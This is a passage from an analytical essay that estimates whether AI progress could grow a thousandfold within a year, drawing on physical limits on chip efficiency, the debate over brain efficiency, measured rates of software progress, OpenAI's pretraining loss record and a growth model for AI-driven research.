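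Ho and colleagues estimate the number of transistor switches per operation by starting from a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch during each operation, so they take 30 switches as the minimum. Their maximum is 3,000, to allow for the control circuits that any practical chip needs, which can be extensive. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier has perhaps 4,800. Even after allowing for the large part of the chip that does other jobs, they estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors as the bare minimum.

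They then calculated the result many times, each time drawing a random value from the plausible range for each quantity. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision. If the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, this corresponds to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits, roughly 200 times the efficiency of an H100, with a rough range of 50 to 1,000 times. Nvidia's B200 has already narrowed the gap, using 0.44 joules per trillion operations. The 16-bit estimate is still about 130 times as efficient, a level that 40% annual growth would reach in around 14 years.

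A more fundamental limit applies to any computer that erases information, whatever its design. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat:

*E ≥ kT ln 2*

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can power at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

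Forethought converts this into arithmetic operations. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one must erase about eight bits, plus a few more from intermediate steps. At ten erasures per operation, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The best current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule at low precision, around 6.5 OOMs below the limit. Forethought rounds this gap to about 6 OOMs and, using an estimate from Ho and colleagues, says about 2 of those are available within the present technology.

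The remaining 4 OOMs would be hard to get. Ho and colleagues note that a transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to store a bit reliably, and that conventional chips turn nearly all of that energy into heat at every switch. A chip that kept losing this energy would fall 1 or 2 OOMs short of Forethought's ceiling even if its wires used none. Getting closer would require a different kind of computer, with circuits that recover the energy they store.

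Reversible computing could in principle go past Landauer's limit, because a reversible computer never erases information. Each step keeps enough information to work out its inputs from its outputs, so the computer can run the calculation backwards and recover most of the energy. Engineers would have to redesign circuits from scratch, because the signals must change gradually and arrive at carefully matched times. Few people are working on it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, reports that statistical physicists mostly regard the idea as a non-starter. Much more capable AI researchers might still find a way, but they would have to invent the technology and then build an industry to manufacture it. Reversible computing is therefore more plausible as a source of growth late in a takeoff than as the cause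 of a sudden one.

### The chip technology feedback loop

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips run more and better AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues expect this loop to start after the software loop because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside specialised companies, leaving little written material to train AI on. They also note that the work is more varied than software research and that engineers have to test many of their ideas on physical equipment.

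Each turn of the loop has several delays. A factory can sometimes start printing a finished design within weeks. An improvement to the manufacturing process takes months longer because engineers must fit it into a working factory, and a better lithography machine must be built and then installed. New materials can take longer still. These delays come before the five to ten months it takes to turn a wafer into working compute.

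The factories then have to produce the new chips in large numbers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that matching the number of chips already in use takes about 12 months, based on Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling about every 12 months. A developer could equip one training run sooner by getting a larger share of the first chips.

These delays would limit the first year's gain even under generous assumptions. Suppose that on the first day of a takeoff, AI systems finish a chip design ten times as good as the best existing one, which is about six years' progress at recent rates. Suppose also that factories can start making it immediately and make as many chips in a year as already exist. If the new chips take five months to reach data centres, the world has 3.6 times as much computing capacity at the end of the year as it would have had with the old design. If they take ten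 months, it has 1.75 times as much. The gain is 0.2 to 0.6 OOMs, even though the design improved by a full OOM. A laboratory that bought enough of the first new chips to replace its whole fleet could get the full OOM, but it would see no gain for at least five months.

Over several years the loop looks much stronger. Its strength depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which for chips is the number of times hardware efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If *r* is above one, each doubling comes faster than the one before, as long as AI does the research and nothing else holds it back. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) begins with a historical estimate of about five doublings of computation per dollar for each doubling of all research inputs, and adjusts it step by step:

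- Research inputs include equipment and materials as well as thinking. If thinking accounts for 60% of them, automating it alone gives an *r* of about 3.
- Better chips can train more capable AI researchers as well as run more of them. This might double *r* to about 6.
- Researchers have already made many of the easier discoveries, which might bring *r* down to about 4.
- Many experts believe that the present technology is nearing fundamental limits, so the true figure is probably lower again.

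Forethought still expects *r* to be well above one and gives about a 65% chance that this loop could accelerate by itself. The 60% share and the doubling are rough guesses, and the historical estimate covers a period when engineers could keep shrinking transistors and lowering numerical precision.

The physical limits also suggest that such a high *r* couldn't last. A 130-fold improvement is about seven doublings, and with an *r* of 4, researchers would achieve all seven before doubling cumulative effort twice. Returns would almost certainly fall well before then, unless someone had found a successor to CMOS. Growth from better chips could therefore accelerate for a few turns of the loop, each lasting many months, and then slow down.

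### Whether the brain is near the limit

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell uses the human brain to argue against a sudden leap in hardware. He reasons that if the brain were 6 orders of magnitude short of the practical limits of efficiency, chips could keep improving by about that much after matching it. That improvement might ordinarily take two decades, but an intelligence explosion could make it much faster. If the brain is already near the limits, chips that match it will have little room left for the improvement that would drive a sudden takeoff.

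Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell puts it within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size. He argues that a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt of energy, roughly 50 times Landauer's minimum, and that signals lose energy along every nanometre of wire. He also treats a synapse, a connection between two nerve cells, as an analogue multiplier that needs about 100,000 charged particles to reach 8-bit precision. By his estimate, a 2021 graphics chip did about as much computation as a brain, used 30 times as much power, and was only 1 or 2 orders of magnitude from its limits.

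*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's physics. Representing a bit reliably may take a lot of energy, but a computer can in principle recover all of it except Landauer's minimum. An 8-bit multiplication can be digital rather than analogue, with a theoretical minimum of less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's figure was about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive coasting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which do lose this energy, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently.

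Cannell's account of energy use in wires met strong objections, even as applied to conventional electronics. It treats a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses energy to copy the bit to the next. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a contest, partly funded by Cannell, for the best technical arguments on the question. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, objected that the voltage along a short wire rises almost everywhere at once, so there is no chain of copies. Another contestant calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's supposed minimum of about 10. A thick cable is a poor guide to what is practical inside a chip, where losses of 10 to 100 femtojoules are typical, but the calculation shows that those losses come from engineering constraints. The organiser,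 who had previously given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit. He mentions that chemical signals elsewhere in biology use billions of molecules to convey about five bits, which is probably wasteful.

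Even if the brain is very energy-efficient, that wouldn't limit AI much. One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), in which Cannell applied his argument to takeoff, replied that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. By Cannell's figures, a brain uses about 10 watts and a chip with similar throughput uses 300, so a one-gigawatt data centre could power more than 3 million such chips. They would be less efficient than brains, but their owner might accept that. Another participant had made the same point by noting that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet flies faster and carries passengers.

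Cannell's reply that hardware arrives slowly also applies here. In 2023 he pointed out that Nvidia didn't yet produce a million high-end chips in a year. By late 2025, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips between them. Production grew faster than his remark might have suggested, but it still took years, so his point about delay is much stronger than his point about the brain.

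Another objection, from a reader of *Brain Efficiency*, is that Cannell's argument assumes a takeoff begins when hardware becomes as efficient as the brain. It could instead begin when algorithms become as capable as the brain's, while running on chips that use far more energy. How much hardware could still improve would then depend on the chips in use at the time, not on the brain. Present chips could become about 2 OOMs more efficient with CMOS, and perhaps 6 with technologies that nobody yet knows how to manufacture.

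Cannell's narrower conclusion about speed holds even without his estimate of the brain. Hardware is very unlikely to improve by many orders of magnitude within days or weeks, because that would require new chips and probably a new industry to make them. His broader suggestion, that hardware has little room to improve beyond human level, doesn't follow. Better chips could add a great deal to a takeoff that lasts several years.

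Better chips contribute little within a single year. If they improve at recent rates, the factor left for software to supply falls from 40–170 to roughly 27–113. Even if AI systems designed a tenfold better chip on the first day, and a laboratory replaced its whole fleet with it before the year ended, software would still have to supply a factor of 4–17.

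## How fast software efficiency has risen and how much room is left

If chips improve at recent rates, software efficiency would have to rise 27- to 113-fold for a thousandfold gain within a year. Most estimates put recent software progress at two- to fourfold a year, so progress would have to be several times faster. Some of the recent progress also depended on growing supplies of compute, and the part that did not may be as small as 9% a year.

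### Measuring a saving in computation

Researchers measure software efficiency by holding performance fixed and seeing how much less computation reaches it each year. The fixed performance can be a score on a test. For language models it is often the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is:

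*loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)*

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p(tokenᵢ)* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

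Loss usually falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add computation. Researchers can extend the curve for old methods to estimate how much computation those methods would need to match a new model. This estimate is an extrapolation, because nobody trains obsolete designs with modern amounts of computation to check it.

Economists often express such growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A tripling in a year is 1.10 log points, and a doubling is 0.69.

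### Training a model and running it

Training efficiency and inference efficiency can change at different rates or in opposite directions. Suppose a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each token. Researchers then find a way to train an equally good model of the same size with a third of the computation. Training efficiency has tripled, but inference efficiency hasn't changed.

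The developer might instead train a much smaller model for much longer. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates that each OOM saved in running the model requires one to two OOMs of extra training. If it requires one, the developer uses 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training and 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. Compared with the original model, inference is then ten times as efficient and training is less than a third as efficient.

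| | Training computation | Computation per token | Training efficiency | Inference efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 1 | 1 |
| New method, same size | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 3 | 1 |
| New method, a tenth of the size | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 0.3 | 10 |

The tenfold saving in the last row comes from extra training compute, not from better methods. Someone who looked only at the cost of running the model would mistake it for a gain in software efficiency.

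*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats inference efficiency as more important than training efficiency for automated research, because inference efficiency determines how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply.

### The main estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation, without retraining any of the models, that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and year of publication, and they attributed the effect of the year to better methods. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The sample ends before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,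 so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

The figure for image recognition is similar. *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's earlier estimate of 16 months for image recognition falls inside that interval.

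In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the amounts of compute that leading developers use. This accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that bring larger savings at larger scales. The most important was the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all present language models. All the other changes together contributed a factor of about 2.6 over the eleven years, or only 9% a year.

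Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of better models from the effect of better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly documented recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses aren't comparable across models trained on different text, so they used scores from ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

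For inference, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. It uses open-weight models, which any company can download and offer, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After removing hardware improvements of about 1.3-fold a year, the paper finds that software efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Tadepalli converts the 3.2-fold gain to 1.17 log points.

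That estimate measures the right quantity for automated research, but it rests on a small set of models from April 2024 to November 2025. It excludes hardware progress but not the exchange of training compute for inference compute shown in the table above. Some of the 3.2-fold gain may therefore come from extra training compute that developers used to make their models smaller.

Another approach is to estimate software progress from the length of the tasks AI can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023, the time horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 131 days, or grown almost sevenfold a year. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) attribute 46% of this growth to algorithms and the rest to compute. On that estimate,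 software alone would have lengthened the horizon about 2.4-fold a year.

The 46% is algorithmic progress's share of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured in logs. Algorithmic progress contributes 1.27 log points a year (about 3.6-fold), and training compute contributes 1.50 (4.5-fold). The interval for algorithmic progress runs from twofold to 37-fold a year, so its share could be anywhere from 31% to 71%. The rate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues would give 40%, and an analysis based on an index of many benchmarks gives 52%. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they all assume that a given growth in effective compute has the same effect whether it comes from software or from chips.

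| What the estimate holds fixed | Type | Gain per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of language models | Training | 2.7-fold (1.8–6.4) | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Accuracy in recognising images | Training | 2.5-fold (1.4–8) | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| Loss, extrapolated to large scale | Training | 2.2-fold | Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues |
| The same, without scale-dependent gains | Training | 1.09-fold | Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues |
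| Ten easy benchmarks, small scale | Training | 1.9-fold | Patel and Han |
| Score on science questions | Inference | 3.2-fold (1.5–6.8) | Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues |
| Length of tasks | Training | 3.6-fold (2–37) | Whitfill and colleagues |

### Innovations that need scale

In log points, the highest central estimate in the table is more than ten times the lowest. Most of this gap comes from how each estimate treats scale-dependent innovations, which save little computation in a small training run and a lot in a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

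Two scaling laws of different steepness produce this pattern. Suppose the loss is *E + A × C⁻ᵃ* with the old method and *E + B × C⁻ᵇ* with the new one, where *C* is the training computation and *E* is the loss that no amount of computation can remove. The old method reaches the new method's loss when the two expressions are equal, and solving for its computation gives:

*efficiency gain = k × C^(b/a − 1)*

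where *k* is a constant. If the curves are equally steep, *b* equals *a* and the gain is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger, the gain grows with *C*. In Davidson's example, *b* needs to be only about 11% larger than *a*.

Part of the progress that analysts have credited to the transformer happened because developers kept building larger transformers after its invention, and it would not have happened if compute had stopped growing in 2017. In this case the software factor depends on the amount of computation, although the identity for effective compute treats the two as separate.

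Compute would have much less time to grow in a fast takeoff, so software might improve more slowly than the historical figures suggest. Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the correction is small for estimates that compare one year with the next. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The company would report a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match that model. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold, which is about a quarter less growth on a log scale.

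These numbers are also invented, and only the companies have the real ones. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains and guesses that companies calculate them without the correction.

The 2.2-fold rate from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues is probably too high for a fast takeoff because it includes extra savings that came from eleven years of growth in compute. Their 9% rate leaves out scale-dependent discoveries, so it is probably much too low. Training runs are already so large that a laboratory that made a discovery like the transformer today would get most of the benefit in its next run.

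The 9% figure is also a weak measure of all software progress because experiments on model designs largely miss improvements in training data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of gains. Their total of 1.9-fold a year comes from training runs tens of millions of times smaller than the largest ones. At that size, innovations that depend on scale should contribute little. Software therefore seems to have improved quite quickly even without those innovations, although results from small models on easy benchmarks may not hold for frontier models.

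The estimated rate of progress also depends on the performance target. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Those declines partly reflect better chips, lower profit margins and the use of extra training to reduce the compute needed for inference. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues removed the effect of better hardware and still found that the rate depended strongly on the score they chose.

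Tadepalli combines four of the estimates, giving half the weight to inference prices and a sixth each to language models, image recognition and the 9% figure. The result is 0.92 log points, or 2.5-fold, a year, with a range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold. This range is narrower than the spread of the four estimates, and the 9% figure lies far outside it, because Tadepalli averages the uncertainty reported for each estimate and doesn't add the differences between them.

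A broader definition of software gives a faster rate. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also count fine-tuning, the tools and instructions that developers build around a model, and techniques that let a model think for longer. They assume that software defined this way had been doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year. This assumed rate shouldn't replace rates based on narrower definitions in a calculation that measures progress by training compute.

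### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

All of these estimates rely on public models, small experiments or prices. In November 2026, OpenAI released a record of its own models' losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents this record as a way to follow progress in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage and that later methods mainly put that intelligence to use.

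*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. Their loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

An acceleration of this size is surprising because a scaling law predicts the opposite. If loss follows *E + A × C⁻ᵃ*, with *C* now standing for effective compute, it falls at the rate:

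*yearly fall in loss = a × g × (loss − E)*

where *g* is the growth of effective compute in log points a year. As the loss approaches its floor *E*, the last term shrinks, so steady growth in effective compute gives a slower and slower fall. For the fall to become seven times faster, *g* has to rise more than sevenfold.

If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing tenfold a year before 2026, it would now have to be growing more than ten-million-fold a year, which is not believable. If it is growing tenfold a year now, it must have grown by less than 40% a year before 2026. The second possibility fits what outsiders know about OpenAI, so the sharp bend in the record is probably due as much to a slow period before 2026 as to fast progress since.

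Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop of 0.08 slightly exceeds the fitted line's total fall from late 2022 to early 2026. The slow early trend therefore averages one large improvement with a long plateau.

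gw (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for the plateau and what followed. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while its research continued and its supply of chips grew. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had five or six months to use its spare compute in one or more larger runs before GPT-6.2 Astra. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

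The measurement could also exaggerate the bend. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The new one tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so an equally good model would have a higher loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the plateau would look flatter than it was. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of test data. Mowshowitz himself thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

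### What the loss record implies about software

The record plots loss against time, so any fall in loss could come from better software, more computation or both. For example, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, but the equal scores are evidence of better software only if GPT-5.5 needed less computation to train. To calculate the efficiency gain, outsiders would need each model's training computation and the scaling curve for the older methods.

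gw's explanation includes some of each. Two years of accumulated research would count as software efficiency, but the later runs on spare chips would count as compute. Neither source could keep growing at the same pace once OpenAI had used up the backlog. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR researcher who thinks that greater compute efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. This favours software, but the researcher gives no figures for OpenAI's models.

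The record is good evidence that pretraining had not run out of improvements. Raschka (2026) draws this more modest conclusion in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and it would hold whether the gains came from better methods or larger runs.

Loss also misses a lot of software progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic's models and noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward models for solving problems and behaving as intended. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

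AI abilities improved faster during the plateau in loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers were then using more reinforcement learning and letting models spend more computation on each answer, so only part of this acceleration was a gain in efficiency. Progress didn't accelerate on the fourth measure, which allowed models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

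The mismatch was reversed in 2026, when the loss fell sharply but two broad capability indices stayed on their existing trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model that gains more from longer reasoning could then keep up on the indices without predicting text any better.

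A model can also be very capable and still have a high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Nobody is likely to build such a model except to evade a limit on loss, but subtler changes in training could also shift the loss. The floor *E* is unknown too, so the record doesn't show how much further the loss could fall.

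### How far software could go

Davidson and Houlden estimate the remaining room by comparing AI with people. They assume that training an AI system that can do all the work of AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP. They estimate that training efficiency could improve by about 4 OOMs from there before it matched human learning, which implies that a person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP. A common rough calculation gives the same figure, since a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years) does 10²⁴ operations.

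Davidson and Houlden then add possible gains beyond human learning, such as better data and better learning algorithms. This gives a total range of 6 to 16 OOMs, of which 2 to 12 lie beyond the human level. They say this part involves "a fair amount of guesswork" and call it a massive remaining uncertainty. The range is for training, so it doesn't directly apply to the compute needed to run a model.

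Even the first 4 OOMs depend on the starting point. If better methods let developers reach the same ability with 10²⁶ FLOP, training the system would take only 2 OOMs more compute than human learning.

One argument that software could learn more efficiently than humans relies on Chinchilla scaling, a rule DeepMind researchers published in 2022. They found that a developer with a fixed amount of computation should train a model on about 20 tokens of data for each parameter, or adjustable number in the network. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. If each counts as a parameter, a person would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens under this rule, or 2 million every second for 32 years. By this standard the brain is far too large for its experience, and a smaller network with more experience could learn as much with less computation.

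James Tillman doubts the part of the estimate that rests on the Chinchilla scaling rule. Caution is warranted because researchers found the rule by training transformers on text, and nobody has shown that it holds for brains, which may learn quite differently. A synapse isn't obviously equivalent to a parameter, and a second of sight and sound has no clear equivalent in tokens. The rule also assumes that more data is available. An animal can't get more experience at will, so a brain that is large for its data may be a good way to learn from the little it has.

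Cannell argues that the brain's hardware is close to physical limits and that the brain also learns efficiently. If he is right about learning, most of the 2 to 12 OOMs beyond human learning may not exist. This claim doesn't depend on the disputed physics of wires, so it could be true even if his claim about energy is false. But it gives little reason to doubt the first 4 OOMs, because an efficient brain shows that a system can reach human ability with far less computation than present methods use. Developers may still find the brain's methods hard to discover or copy.

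Human learning is also probably not the best possible. People forget, sleep, and spend much of their lives on activities that teach them little about science or engineering. A developer can choose every page that a model reads and copy what the model learns into any number of other systems. These advantages make it likely that software can become more efficient than human learning, but they don't support any particular estimate of how many orders of magnitude remain.

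Even 4 OOMs would be more than enough for the first year of a fast takeoff, because software has to supply only a factor of 27 to 113, or 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs. The limits would matter in the first year only if developers had already come close to the efficiency of human learning and Cannell were right that little further improvement is possible.

The more immediate difficulty is speed. At the historical rate of 2.7-fold a year for training, software efficiency would take 3.3 to 4.8 years to rise by that factor, and at the 3.2-fold rate from inference prices, 2.8 to 4 years. To rise that much in one year, it would have to grow roughly three to five times as fast as it has.

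## Whether software progress can feed itself

To contribute its share to a fast takeoff, software efficiency would have to rise three to five times as fast as it has so far. AI systems might achieve this by doing the research themselves. Suppose a developer has AI systems that can do everything its human researchers do, and a fixed number of chips to run them on. If the systems find a method that halves the computation needed to run them, the same chips can run twice as many. The larger workforce then looks for the next improvement, and each one it finds enlarges the workforce again. Better training methods also contribute to this feedback loop, but they make the AI researchers more capable rather than more numerous.

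This loop could be the fastest of the three that Davidson and colleagues describe because no step in it requires manufacturing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately. The longest remaining delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improvements such as faster code for running a model, better tools for it to use, and extra training of an existing model avoid most of that wait.

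The workforce could also be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a researcher a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more compute to run than today's models, which may be optimistic.

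A big workforce would speed up research once. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

### The growth equation

Most analyses of this question borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe growth in whole economies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

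*growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)*

Here *A* is software efficiency, *E* is the research effort at that moment, and *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent *λ* allows for duplication of effort. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling them multiplies the rate by only about 1.5, because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, then each time software efficiency doubles, the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve it halves.

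When people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. When AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *E* is proportional to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Putting *A* in place of *E* gives:

*growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)*

As software improves, its growth rate rises if *λ* is larger than *β* and gradually falls if *λ* is smaller. The ratio *λ/β* is *r*, the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when *r* exceeds 1. With no duplication, this is the same *r* that describes chips, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

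The equation also shows how to estimate *r* from historical data. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the effects of the two exponents must have cancelled out, so *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency triples each year (1.10 log points) while effort doubles (0.69), *r* is about 1.6.

### Ten doublings

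By the same equation, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before if there is no duplication. The table below starts with a doubling time of six months, or fourfold growth a year, which is near the top of the measured rates.

| r | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for ten doublings, with duplication |
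|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 7.2 years | 26.7 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 | The same time | 6 months | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.1 months | 3.1 years | 4.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

With duplication, the factor becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). The last column sets λ to 0.3, the median in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* This value accounts for both duplication and researchers' need for computing power to run experiments. For a given *r*, a smaller λ keeps growth closer to steady, because it makes both the acceleration when *r* is above 1 and the slowdown when *r* is below 1 more gradual.

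Even the progress in the fastest row is too slow for a fast takeoff. Software has to contribute a factor of 27 to 113, or about five to seven doublings. With an *r* of 2 and no duplication, five doublings take almost 17 months. A fast takeoff through this loop therefore also needs a jump in speed at the start, which a sudden supply of millions of AI researchers might provide.

Suppose that jump is eightfold, so that the first doubling takes about three weeks. With an *r* of 1.2 and no duplication, software reaches the required factor in three to four months. With an *r* of 0.7, it takes 7 to 14 months, so the takeoff might still finish within a year even though each doubling takes longer than the last. An *r* above 1 matters more for what happens afterwards.

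With an *r* of 2, the equation implies that doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 20 months. This is impossible, so the equation must stop applying at some point. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few per cent a year, and it may fail badly when research effort multiplies tenfold in months. The amount of improvement to find is also limited. Davidson and Houlden estimate 6 to 16 OOMs, which would allow roughly 20 to 53 doublings.

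### Estimates from past research

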